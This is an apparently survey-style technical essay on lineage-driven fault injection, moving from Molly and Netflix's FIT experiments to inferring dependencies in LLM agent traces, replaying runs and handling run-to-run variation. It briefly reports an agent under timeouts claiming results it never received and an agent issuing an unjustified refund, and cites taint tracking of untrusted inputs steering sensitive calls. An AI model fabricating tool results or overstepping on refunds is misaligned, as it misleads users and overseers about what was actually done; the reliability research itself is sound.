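Flux keeps two copies of a data-processing program in step, so that either can take over from the other without losing, repeating or reordering any data. For one input and up to 22 rounds, Molly needed 187 runs to check Flux against 6.2 × 10⁷⁶ possible combinations of faults, and found none that broke it. The result for Paxos covers only the guarantee that machines never decide on different values. It doesn't cover the guarantee that they eventually decide, because that depends on delays that Molly doesn't simulate.

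Efficient fallbacks, which run only when needed, take more runs to test, as the two broadcast programs illustrate. When every machine resends all the time, the lineage of each run contains so many routes that Molly needed only 11 runs. With acknowledgements, the spare routes appear only after a loss, and Molly needed 673 runs even though the space of possible faults was about 260,000 times smaller.

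### Live traffic at Netflix

Molly works on programs written in Dedalus, a rule-based language that makes lineage easy to record. Netflix had far too many applications to rewrite, and some ran partners' code that its engineers couldn't see. But it had a tracing service and a fault injection service, FIT, which can fail a chosen call within a single customer's request. Alvaro and colleagues placed the search between these two services and had to find substitutes for almost everything Molly relied on.

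Alvaro and colleagues used call graphs as lineage. A call graph records which services took part in answering a request. It is much coarser than Molly's lineage and contains no alternatives, so every service in it looks essential. To find the alternatives over time, the tool kept a long-lived model of the ways each kind of request could succeed. Whenever a request survived an experiment, the tool added that request's call graph to the model, then solved for cuts, the sets of faults that would defeat every known way of succeeding.

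A call graph can also contain services that the answer did not depend on. In a sample shop that Tan and colleagues tested, for example, the page still loads when the advertisement service fails. Such coarse lineage wastes some runs, but the loop corrects it. The tool fails the advertisement service in one experiment, the request succeeds, and the new support omits the service. After that, no minimal cut contains it.

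Replaying requests was harder. Netflix had no test environment of realistic size, so all experiments ran on real customers' requests. Engineers couldn't record a request and resend it later, because the services' internal data and even their software versions might have changed by then, and some requests alter data each time they run. Alvaro and colleagues instead sorted requests into classes and treated the next request in a class as a replay of the previous one.

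Ideally, two requests would share a class exactly when the same combinations of faults defeat both. Nobody can observe that directly, so the tool put requests in the same class if they used the same set of services when nothing failed. It also had to determine the class when a request arrived, before any service had handled it. A classifier trained on past traffic predicted the class from the web address, device type and other request details, and made no prediction when its confidence was low. The gateway then attached the chosen faults to a small fraction of the matching requests.

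A class defined this way can mix requests that should be separate. Suppose two requests call an advertising service, one to decorate a page and the other to bill an advertiser. Only the second fails without the service. If the tool tests the fault on the first, the request succeeds, and the tool records for the whole class a support that omits the service. The real cut then no longer satisfies the formula, so later searches won't try that fault alone. A wrong support does more damage than a wrong cut because the loop tests every cut but accepts supports without testing them.

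Identical requests can run differently, for instance when a cache happens to be empty. *Co-evolving Tracing and Fault Injection with Box of Pain* (Bittman, Miller and Alvaro, 2019) measured this variation by running the Redis database 2,000 times in each of several set-ups and counting the distinct patterns of communication. A few patterns accounted for most runs. In the two most varied set-ups, one with four clients and one with simulated congestion, about 300 patterns covered 99% of runs. This is encouraging, but it comes from a small program with fixed input, and a system with around a hundred changing services may vary more.

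Alvaro and colleagues first considered using the response code to decide whether a request had succeeded. But applications used the codes inconsistently, and a request could return "200 OK" while the customer saw an error. They instead used reports that customers' devices already sent to Netflix about whether people could browse, see a video's details and play it. Some injected faults also broke the reporting, so the tool counted a missing report as a failure, because the team preferred investigating false alarms to missing real failures.

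Each experiment affected several requests, and the tool recorded a bug only if more than 75% of them failed. This threshold filters out requests that failed for unrelated reasons, but it also misses faults that affect only some customers. In an experiment with five requests, at least four would have to fail. If a set of faults broke each request independently with probability one half, the tool would record a bug only about 19% of the time.

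The main case study was App Boot, the request that loads the Netflix application and its first list of videos. In one early experiment, the tool made a cache that stores this list ready-made fail. Customers noticed nothing, and the new call graph showed a group of previously unseen services that assembled the list from scratch. After that, the tool tested failures of the cache only in combination with failures in the new group.

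The search ran out of candidates after just under 200 experiments. Any of the 11 critical failures it found could stop customers from watching, and several needed a combination of faults. The earlier *monkeys in lab coats* reports six critical bugs from 200 experiments, while the later *monkeys in lab coats ii* reports 11 from the same number. Both experiment counts are round, so the later total may include results from a few more runs or a second look at the old ones.

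These results are impressive for a live system, but "covering" App Boot's roughly 2¹⁰⁰ combinations is a much weaker result than clearing Flux. Molly had exact lineage and could repeat runs exactly. At Netflix, the supports, request classes and outcome check were all approximate, and any new software release could change the fallbacks. Alvaro and colleagues called the results preliminary because the tool had been running only a short time. They reported no comparison with random or one-at-a-time injection on App Boot, so we don't know how many of the 11 failures a simpler method would have found.

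Simpler experiments remained common at Netflix. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) describes a Netflix platform that also uses FIT. Most of the platform's experiments slow down or fail one service and check that the whole system stays healthy.

### Choosing which cut to test next

Coarse call graphs can produce more cuts than anyone has time to test. Alvaro and colleagues wanted to start with the faults most likely to occur together, but left this to future work. Ramasubramanian developed a way to do this in *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2022) and tried it at eBay.

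The method gives each service *j* a probability of failure *p*ⱼ. If failures are independent, the probability of a set of faults is the product of their probabilities. The solver looks for the cut with the largest product. This is equivalent to finding the largest sum of log *p*ⱼ, a standard problem for optimisation software. The most likely cut isn't always the smallest. Two faults with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.01, so the tester would try them before a single fault with probability 0.005.

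Ramasubramanian had no measured failure rates at eBay, so she ranked services by how close they were to the start of the request. A fault near the start is more likely to do damage, and if the request survives it, the tester can rule out a large part of the search space. In the workflow for adding items to a shopping cart, the search found six bugs within a few hours, including one already known to eBay. A simulated random injector would have needed an estimated 157 to 264 experiments to find the same six. In the workflow for completing a purchase, the search ran out of candidates after seven experiments without finding any bugs.

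IntelliFI, which its 2019 paper spells IntelliFT, uses the results of earlier tests to choose what to test next. It starts with random injections, then scores request types, fault types and services. A request type scores higher if it has many untested fault sets and has already revealed failures, and lower the more often the tool has tested it. A fault type's score is based on the share of its injections that exposed a new failure. A service's score is based on how often faults in its interfaces led to failures, on the theory that one team writes each service and tends to repeat its mistakes.

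The tool also skips two kinds of test. If an error passes unchanged from one service to its caller and on up to the user, there is no point in injecting the same error at the calls in between. And if a set of faults has already caused a failure, the tool skips larger sets that contain it.

*Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* reports an experiment in which these two rules cut the average number of injections from 321 to 39 on Train Ticket, a sample application for booking rail travel. The scores did not contribute to this reduction, because the prototype could explore only one request at a time. The experiment therefore did not test the paper's main idea, ordering by feedback.

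The saving also depended on the application. Train Ticket had almost no fault handling, so IntelliFI's developers added recovery code to some randomly chosen calls. Most errors still reached the user, which is when the first rule helps. Tan and colleagues later tested IntelliFI, with similar rules, on a version of Train Ticket that ran two copies of every service. On four requests, it saved only 5% to 12% of the injections that the plain method needed. For placing an order in another sample shop, it cut the number of injections from 301 to 141. The rules seem to save most when there are few fallbacks to find.

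Tan and colleagues also describe a sample shop where a failure of the recommendation service breaks the product page and the shopping cart, but customers can still check out. Whether the failure matters depends on the code that calls the service, so a tool that skipped the test for one request because of a result from another could draw the wrong conclusion.

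## Rebuilding lineage from an agent's trace

Molly can record lineage exactly because its programs consist of explicit rules, and each rule lists the facts it needs. An agent has no such rules. The invoice agent received a customer number and then called the billing service with it. The trace contains the text the language model read and wrote in between, but not what led to that call, so the tester has to infer which earlier results each step depended on.

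An extra dependency only wastes a test run, as with the coarse call graphs at Netflix. A missed dependency is worse, because the formula then treats a broken support as intact, and the tester may skip the experiment that would have exposed a failure.

### Edges from order and from copied values

A trace lists events in the order they happened, but that order is a poor guide to which events depended on which. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that a call may reuse a file from many steps earlier, and that two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record order as a time stamp on each node, never as an edge. They also split each log entry into a node for the call and a node for its result. Fault injection needs that split because a call can take effect even if its result never arrives,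 as with Xu's support ticket.

Some tools still infer dependence partly from the order of steps. *CausalFlow* (2026), which diagnoses failed runs, treats each tool response as dependent on the call that requested it, which is safe. It also treats each reasoning step as dependent on the previous one and on any results the new step refers to. These links form a chain through the whole run, so the answer's lineage includes every result the model mentioned. If the invoice agent remarks that the documentation page was no help, the page becomes part of that lineage.

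Copied values are better evidence of lineage. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, study how an agent can search its own past traces. They link a tool's output to a later call if a string from the output reappears in the call's arguments. The string must be a web address, absolute file path, file name or machine-generated identifier, and must occur in exactly one tool output. They note that such a link records reused text and doesn't demonstrate a causal dependency.

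Requiring a string to occur in only one output avoids guesswork, but it works badly for fault injection. If two services return the same file name, the rule links neither of them to the call that uses it, so the graph omits the redundancy the tester is looking for.

AgentTrails uses a looser rule. It collects identifying strings from each result, such as storage identifiers and file names, and adds an edge whenever a later call refers to one of them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a security tool, records the sources of each argument separately and includes the user's prompt as a node. No tool fault can remove what the user typed, so in the formula the prompt is an input that cannot fail.

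Neither AgentTrails nor the retrieval study reports an accuracy figure for its edges. In the retrieval study, Wang and colleagues did measure whether the edges were useful. They asked 2,000 questions about 1,207 traces and counted how often a search returned all the evidence within a fixed length. A search that used the graph succeeded on 78.4% of questions, compared with 72.8% for one that didn't. The gain disappeared when they removed the copied-value edges, and also when they rewired the graph at random. The edges therefore show which parts of a trace belong together, but two results can belong together without either having led to the other.

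Matching copied values also misses dependencies when the model computes a new value. Suppose the invoice total is 1,200 dollars and the exchange rate is 0.85 euros per dollar. The agent answers 1,020 euros, which appears in no tool result. String matching would not link the answer to the billing service or the exchange rate, although the answer depends on both.

### Edges that a language model proposes

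Another language model can read the trace and fill in such links. AgentTrails starts with the edges from exact matches, then lists weaker candidates, such as a shared search term or column name. A language model proposes changes to this draft, and the software rejects any change that refers to a missing node or points an edge backwards in time. Each edge keeps a label for its source, so a tester can trust the exact matches more than those the model proposed. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct edges by hand in ten traces, but report only that early results are promising.

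*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a related task. Its tool, NeuroTaint, checks whether data from an untrusted source influenced a later sensitive call. It looks first for exact copies, then partial copies, then text with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it shows a language model two versions of the agent's history, one with the source's result replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so the model's answer is a prediction.

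The source influenced the call in half of the test set's 400 scenarios. Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with an existing tool, FIDES, which relies mainly on whether a path of tool calls connects the source to the sensitive call.

| How the source influenced the call | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An exact marker carried over | 15 | 15 | 9 |
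| Partly copied text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning, including data kept from earlier sessions | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| A small part of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| A changed decision, with no text carried over | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No influence (false alarms) | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The path-based tool raised a false alarm in more than half of the scenarios without influence and missed 92 of the 200 cases with real influence. NeuroTaint did much better, but all 13 of its misses involved rewording or changed decisions, which are common in agent runs.

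Each scenario also covers only one source and one later call, while a support may need many links. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real cases. A tool that found each link with that probability, independently of the others, would recover every link in a ten-link support only 51% of the time.

### The model reads everything before every call

A conventional program passes particular values to particular functions. A language model typically reads its whole context (the task and everything returned so far) before each call, so any of it could have affected that call.

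In their survey, Wang and colleagues separate two relations. A step *uses* a result if the harness supplied it, and *depends on* it if a different result would have changed what the step did. A step may use ten documents and depend on one. The harness can log use directly, but identifying dependence takes further work, such as replaying the run or injecting a fault. The model's own explanation isn't enough to show dependence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't need or act on one it never mentions.

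A tester could treat every use as a dependence. Each model output would then have a single derivation, with all earlier results as its premises, and every call in the run would be a cut of size one. If only five of a run's 30 calls mattered, the solver would propose 30 single faults, 25 of them useless. Combining runs increases the waste. If two successful 30-call runs share no calls and five calls mattered in each, 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of faults would break both runs, but the solver would propose 30 × 30 = 900 pairs.

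The inject-and-learn loop can remove some of this excess, as it removed the advertisement service from the shop's supports, but only if the agent does roughly the same thing on each run.

Linking only copied values keeps the graph small but misses dependencies that involve paraphrase, arithmetic, or a decision not to act. Suppose the documentation page had warned that the data warehouse was out of date, so the agent never queried it. The run would have depended on the warning, but the trace would contain no warehouse call to link it to. Negated premises raise the same problem, but here there are no program rules to search for the missing connection.

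Since missed dependencies do more harm than extra ones, testers should probably start from the fuller graph and remove edges only when they have evidence, ideally from running the agent again.

### Removing a result and running again

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, gives the general form of this test. The tester deletes, replaces or neutralises one event, reruns the agent from that point, and compares the outcomes. The comparison depends heavily on whether the agent must repeat its recorded actions or may choose new ones.

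*TrajEvolve* (2026) repeats the recorded actions. In one example, an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean knife on a side table. It searches two drawers, walks to a countertop, takes a knife, walks to a sink, cleans the knife and puts it on the table. Without the walk to the countertop, the agent can't take, clean or place the knife. Without the walk to the sink, only the cleaning becomes impossible. Without the cleaning, every later action still works, but the knife is dirty and the task fails. A tester therefore has to check the outcome as well as whether each action still works.

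Removing a step and repeating the rest works well when actions change a physical or simulated world. It works badly when the agent's job is to gather information, because the recorded actions already contain that information. If a tester removes the customer lookup from the invoice run, the recorded call to the billing service still includes the customer number and the recorded answer is still 1,020 euros. Every tool call would look unnecessary, because removing it would leave the answer unchanged.

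The alternative is to let the model decide again. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search after each deletion, which gave 23,322 comparisons from a sample of 1,000 questions.

To answer one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early search returned a passage that named Linda Lingle but not her party. The agent put her name into its next query, which found the party. Without the first passage, the agent wouldn't have known whose party to look up.

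The overall figures are harder to interpret. In 37% of comparisons, deleting a document worsened a score that combined the answer, the quality of the next query and the number of searches. But the median change was zero, and the answers improved very slightly on average. Some of the harm was probably chance, since a small change to the text can alter what a model does next. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues turned off random sampling to limit this, but they acknowledge that this does not make a model's output fully repeatable.

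*ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for chance. It replays a run up to a chosen step and checks that every result matches the original exactly. It then replaces the agent's next action and lets the agent continue five times. In the control, it keeps the original action and lets the agent continue another five times. It counts only the difference between the two groups as an effect of the replacement.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that when a tester makes the model repeat one decision, the model also repeats all its later decisions. An irrelevant early step can therefore seem important because repeating it gives a crucial later step another chance to go differently. When diagnosing a failure, Shah blames the latest step at which a new decision still reliably changes the outcome. That step often comes before the harmful action, as when an agent decides on an unjustified refund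 one step before it calls the refund tool.

A tester can also keep the call and change its result, which separates the effect of the result from the effect of making the call. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studies models that zoom in on parts of an image before answering. Zooming can make a model more confident in its first guess, whatever the enlarged image shows, so the study replaces the enlarged image with a different one to measure the image's own contribution.

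The same idea applies to the invoice agent. If the tester changes the billing result from 1,200 to 1,300 dollars and the answer moves from 1,020 to 1,105 euros, the answer depends on that result. The agent might have queried the warehouse after an error message, but a plausible wrong number gives it no obvious reason to look elsewhere.

### When no single result is necessary

Removing one result at a time relies on the "but-for" test from law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when there is a backup. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) discusses two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. The house would have burned down even without fire A, yet most people would say that fire A destroyed it.

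This is pre-emption, and agents with good fallbacks produce it all the time. If the tester blocks the billing service and the agent gets the total from the warehouse, the answer is still right, so by the but-for test the billing result played no part in the original run.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a way out. A set of events caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

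- The events and the outcome both happened.
- Changing those events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

In Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Under that condition, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause because his rock never reached the bottle.

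In the invoice run, the corresponding fact is that the agent never called the warehouse. If the warehouse stays unused, removing the billing result leaves the agent without a total, so the billing result was a cause. A tester can arrange this by blocking every tool that the recorded run didn't use, then blocking the billing service as well to test the recorded route. Lineage-driven fault injection also needs to know whether the agent has a fallback, which the tester can find out by blocking only the billing service.

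Sometimes both sources contribute. Halpern and Pearl give an example of overdetermination in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. Removing either one doesn't prevent the fire, even with the other held fixed, because the other did happen. Under Halpern's modified definition, the cause is the pair, and each event is only part of a cause. When nothing is held fixed, such a set is very close to a minimal cut that the tester has confirmed, because changing all of its events prevents the outcome and changing only some of them does not.

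Supports also have a counterpart in this literature. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, analyses a legal test devised by Richard Wright, which an event passes if it was a necessary element of a set sufficient for the outcome. In the terms used here, the event must belong to a support that would not be sufficient without it. Halpern gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition.

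Applying these definitions still takes judgement. Halpern and Pearl stress that what counts as a cause depends on the model of the situation, including which events the modeller chooses to represent. If a model of the rock-throwing records only who threw, Suzy and Billy look identical, so it must also record which rock hit the bottle to tell them apart. A trace helps in the same way by recording which service returned the total. The definitions also assume known equations that determine what happens after each change, but a tester can only estimate a language model's behaviour from repeated runs.

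Another approach is to give each step a share of the credit. Shah does this with Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. The calculation adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome. In a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, Shah's method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero, close to the correct values.

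These scores are useful for sharing blame, but they can't identify cuts. Suppose either of two results is enough for the right answer. Whichever one we add first gets all the credit. If the agent needs both, whichever one we add second gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each result scores one half in both cases. But in the first case the only minimal cut is the pair, while in the second each result is a cut by itself. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) makes the general point that Shapley values do not distinguish causes that can replace each other from causes that work only together.

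To find overdetermination, the tester has to remove results in combination. A run with 30 calls has 435 pairs, and testing them all would be the kind of exhaustive testing that lineage was supposed to avoid. Even imperfect edges help the tester choose which pairs to test, because two results that contain the same total are a much better pair than a total and an unrelated web page.

### Errors, confirmations and changes of plan

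Some results affect a run without supplying data for the answer. The timeout in step 2 of the invoice run caused the second call to the billing service. The survey's term for this relation is *trigger*, meaning that one event caused another to happen at all. The harness can log the trigger if it retries automatically after a timeout, but the tester has to infer it if the model chose to retry.

The correct answer did not depend on the timeout, because the agent would have had the total sooner if the first call had worked. A tester can therefore keep the trigger in the graph but leave it out of the support, if the fault model contains only visible faults. A silent fault produces no error message, so a fallback triggered by an error message would never start.

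Confirmations cause a different difficulty, because a trace may not show whether the agent needed them. In a variation on the Hawaii question, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe an agent that has already read that Lingle was a Republican when it finds another passage about her party. Removing the later passage would change nothing, and the natural graph gives the fact two derivations, either of which is enough. But the trace could look exactly the same if the agent's instructions were to answer only when two sources agree. Both passages would then be premises of one derivation, and losing either would stop the answer.

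Replays can separate these possibilities. The tester removes each passage alone and then both together:

| Result of the replays | What it suggests |
| --- | --- |
| Removing either passage stops the answer | The agent needs both |
| Only removing both stops the answer | Either passage is enough |
| Removing both changes nothing | The agent has another source, or the model already knew the answer |

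Changing a passage instead of removing it would be a poor test here because the two sources would then disagree, which might lead the agent to search further.

A search that looks unused can also change the agent's plan. Suppose the agent had looked up an exchange rate because the documentation page said that the billing service reports all amounts in US dollars. The word "dollar" in the rate request might also have come from the billing result, so the trace would not show that the request depended on the page. If the page were missing, the agent might report 1,200 euros. A tester who dropped the web search because the agent copied nothing from it would miss this failure, which one replay without the page could reveal.

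### The invoice run as a graph

In the run as first described, the agent really did ignore the documentation page. Its edges are:

| From | To | What passed between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's task | Customer lookup C, step 1 | Customer's name |
| Result of C | Both calls to billing service B, steps 2 and 3 | Customer number |
| Timeout in step 2 | Second call to B, step 3 | A reason to try again (trigger) |
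| Result of B, step 3 | Exchange-rate call F, step 5 | Source currency, if the task didn't give it |
| User's task | Exchange-rate call F, step 5 | Target currency |
| Result of B, step 3 | Answer, step 6 | Total in dollars |
| Result of F, step 5 | Answer, step 6 | Exchange rate |

Tracing back from the answer leads to the exchange rate, the dollar total and the customer number, so the answer depended on the successful calls to C, B and F. It did not depend on web search S, whose page has no outgoing edge, or on the call that timed out. We don't need to know where the agent learned the source currency, because B is in the support either way.

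We can draw this graph with confidence only because we built the example. The methods above would give a tester different pictures of the same run:

| Method | Tool calls that the answer appears to need |
| --- | --- |
| Link each call to the one before it | All five, including S and the timeout |
| Match copied text only | None, because the answer is a newly calculated number |
| Remove one call and repeat the recorded actions | None, because those actions already contain the data |
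| Block one tool and let the agent react | C, B and F, but not B if the warehouse has a copy |
| Change one result to a plausible wrong value | C, B and F, unless the agent notices the change |

If each tool either works or stays blocked for the whole run, the graph gives the formula C ∨ B ∨ F, and the solver would propose three single-fault cuts. Two of the methods can recover all three tools, and both require new runs of the agent. They may disagree about B. If changing the billing total changes the answer but blocking the billing service does not, the agent has another way to get the total.

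## The search on one agent task, and why one run is not enough

The lineage graph of the invoice run gave the formula C ∨ B ∨ F, which means the agent fails if it loses the customer lookup (C), the billing service (B) or the exchange-rate tool (F). The inject-and-learn loop can start from this formula. For now, we assume that a blocked tool returns an error on every call and that the agent always behaves the same way under the same faults.

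The tester doesn't know which fallbacks exist. In this example, the warehouse W holds a copy of every invoice and a web search S can find the day's exchange rate, but nothing can replace the customer lookup.

### Six injected runs

| Run | Tools blocked | Result | Minimal cuts after the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Succeeds with C, B and F | {C}, {B}, {F} |
| 1 | C | Fails | {C} (confirmed), {B}, {F} |
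| 2 | B | Succeeds with C, W and F | {C}, {F}, {B, W} |
| 3 | F | Succeeds with C, B and S | {C}, {B, W}, {B, F}, {F, S} |
| 4 | B and F | Succeeds with C, W and S | {C}, {B, W}, {F, S} |
| 5 | B and W | Fails | {B, W} is now confirmed too |
| 6 | F and S | Fails | All three are confirmed |

Each success adds a clause. After run 3 the formula is:

(C ∨ B ∨ F) ∧ (C ∨ W ∨ F) ∧ (C ∨ B ∨ S)

The pair {B, F} satisfies all three clauses, because no run so far has used the warehouse and the web search together. Run 4 uses both. It involves no new tools, but it adds the clause (C ∨ W ∨ S), which contains neither B nor F, so {B, F} is no longer a cut.

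Six runs with injected faults are enough to classify all 31 possible fault sets. Of these, 23 contain a confirmed cut and so cause a failure, and the other eight leave a known route intact. A tester could easily find a failing set by picking at random, but the search also identifies the three smallest causes, which are the ones an engineer would fix.

The tester could also find them by trying all single faults, then all pairs, and skipping any set that contains a confirmed cut. This simpler method takes 11 runs, so the lineage search saves only five. If the agent had 25 more tools that were no use for this task, the simpler method would take 436 runs, while the lineage search would still take six.

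### Whole routes or separate parts

This search added one clause for each complete route. A tester could instead note that the total can come from B or W, and the rate from F or S, and compose these alternatives in one graph:

C ∨ (B ∧ W) ∨ (F ∧ S)

The tester can write this formula after run 3. It does not produce {B, F}, so run 4 is unnecessary. Molly's graphs are composed this way because each fact has its own derivations, whereas the Netflix tool recorded whole routes.

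Composing saves much more on larger tasks. The earlier example of ten pieces of data with two sources each has 1,024 complete routes. A search that records whole routes keeps finding false cuts until it has recorded every route. That takes 1,023 successful injected runs, plus ten failed runs to confirm the real cuts. With a composed graph, ten runs reveal the second sources and ten more confirm the cuts. Even if the tester injects at most two faults at once, recording whole routes takes 65 runs, compared with 20 for composing.

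The composed graph rests on the assumption that an agent able to manage each fallback alone can manage several in one run. This is often reasonable for conventional services, where separate code handles each call. But an agent handles every problem in one conversation with a limited number of steps. Runs in *AgentCheck* stop after 10 steps, and those in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* stop after 15 tool calls. After two errors, the invoice agent might run out of steps, or decide that the whole system is down and give up. {B, F} would then be a real cut that the composed graph does not show.

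A reasonable compromise is to choose most tests from the composed graph, then add a run that blocks all the usual sources at once. If the agent copes with that, it can probably cope with fewer faults.

### Faults on single attempts

Persistent faults need only one variable per tool, but transient faults need one per attempt, just as Molly has a separate variable for each message at each time. In the recorded run, the first billing call (B₁) timed out and the second (B₂) returned the total, so the support contains B₂.

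Injecting a fault into B₂ alone may test nothing, because the timeout at B₁ was an accident. If B₁ works next time, the agent has no reason to call B again, so the tester has to inject the first timeout as well. If the agent tries B three times and then the warehouse once, the cut is {B₁, B₂, B₃, W₁}. Five tools with three attempts each have 32,767 possible fault sets, so the tester also needs a limit on how long faults last, like Molly's EFF.

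In an *AgentCheck* experiment, the weakest of five agents handled only three of ten timeout scenarios correctly. In the others, it tended to claim a result it had never received. With an automatic retry, it passed all ten. But the fault affected only one call, so the retry received the normal response. If the timeout had persisted, the retry would have failed too.

### Injecting the faults and pairing the runs

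*AgentCheck* compares two or three runs of the same task. In the clean run, the agent calls its real tools, and the workbench stores each response under the tool's name, arguments and call number. In the faulty run, the agent starts again and receives the stored response whenever it repeats a stored call. At one chosen call, the workbench replaces the response with one of 12 faults, such as a timeout or an outdated value. An optional third run repeats the same fault after the developer has added a fix.

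Stored responses keep the data the same in both runs, so the tester won't mistake a new exchange rate for an effect of the fault. But they cover only the calls the agent made in the first run. If the tester blocks the billing service and the agent turns to the warehouse, the workbench has no stored response and sends the call to the real tool. The lineage search needs these live calls, because otherwise no new fallback could appear. They can also change real data, so the workbench's developers recommend read-only or isolated servers. To run the six tests above, a tester would have to extend the workbench to block a tool on every call and to combine faults.

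*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* presents a tool, llmmas-otel, that can apply several fault rules in one run. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation produces a record called a span. A developer marks the places where agents call models, call tools or send each other messages. A rule can then, for example, make a certain tool time out when the planning agent calls it. The injector records the fault and the rule in the same span that a normal run would have, so a tester can compare the traces of the faulty and normal runs and see where they diverge.

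The span also shows whether the fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of runs, because in the rest the agent never called the tool after the fault was due. The study excluded those remaining runs, but a lineage search can use them, because an agent that succeeds without calling a blocked tool has revealed a support that does not depend on that tool.

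Comparing two traces doesn't prove that the fault caused the difference between them. The llmmas-otel developers delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They ran 30 tasks five times each with the delay and five times without it. Runs with the delay took 59 seconds longer on average, although the median increase was under seven seconds. They attributed this to the delay cascading through later steps. But a short delay normally doesn't change the text that the models read, so much of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing fault-free runs with each other would help to settle this.

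### Equal faults, different runs

The search has so far assumed that the same faults produce the same run. Alvaro calls this internal determinism. His completeness guarantee depends on it, and he left randomised programs to future research.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each one at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely one.

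Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated the model's part in the variation between runs by using simulated tools that always give the same result for the same input. Six models ran 19 short tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87 in which tools they called and in what order, but only 0.69 in the arguments. In 60% of cases where two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps. Differences in arguments had little effect on whether the answer was right, but they matter for replay because a store that looks up responses by exact arguments will miss many calls.

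Setting the temperature to 0 does not make runs identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents in 12 configurations, ten times on each of 500 software problems. Overall scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. One reason is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, and this can change which token scores highest.

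In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. The run that continued with "Let me search" then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the one that continued with "Let me check" searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

A lineage search works on one task at a time, so variation between runs of the same task matters more than variation in overall scores. In one configuration, Devstral-2, the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of problems on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. So on about 27% of problems, five identical attempts would typically include both successes and failures. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents, reports overall scores within 0.84 percentage points of each other over six runs at temperature 0,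 but such close scores can hide variation on individual questions because gains and losses can cancel out.

Newer models still vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, with five runs per task and the temperature at 0 wherever the provider allowed it. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs have the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models had modest average scores, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

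The same fault can test an agent differently from one run to the next. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reports a successful change to a flight reservation without making the change. In one run, the agent rereads the reservation before telling the customer that the flight has changed, while in another it tells the customer first. In 44 runs across the paper's experiments, the agent relied on an injected error and also came across evidence against it. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in 17 of those runs and afterwards in 27, depending on what the agent chose to read next.

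### How many failures confirm a cut

In a deterministic search, one failure confirms a cut. But suppose that with F blocked, the invoice agent succeeds 20% of the time, because it only sometimes searches the web. A single run would fail 80% of the time, and the tester would then wrongly record that the agent has no fallback.

More runs make this mistake less likely. If the runs are independent, the chance of 13 failures in a row is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. For 14 it is 4.4%. The tester therefore needs 14 failures without a success before the chance of such a result falls below 5%. Rarer successes take much longer to rule out:

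| Chance of success under the faults | Failures in a row needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A lucky success does more damage than an unlucky failure, for the same reason that wrong supports did at Netflix. If the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, a single run has a 20% chance of adding a support that hides a serious weakness. Repeating the run makes this worse if any success is enough to add a support, because 14 runs have a 96% chance of at least one success.

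The tester therefore has to choose a success rate that counts as surviving, perhaps 80%, and add a support only if the agent reaches that rate. Netflix's 75% rule was a threshold of this kind. A cut is then a set of faults that pushes the success rate below the threshold.

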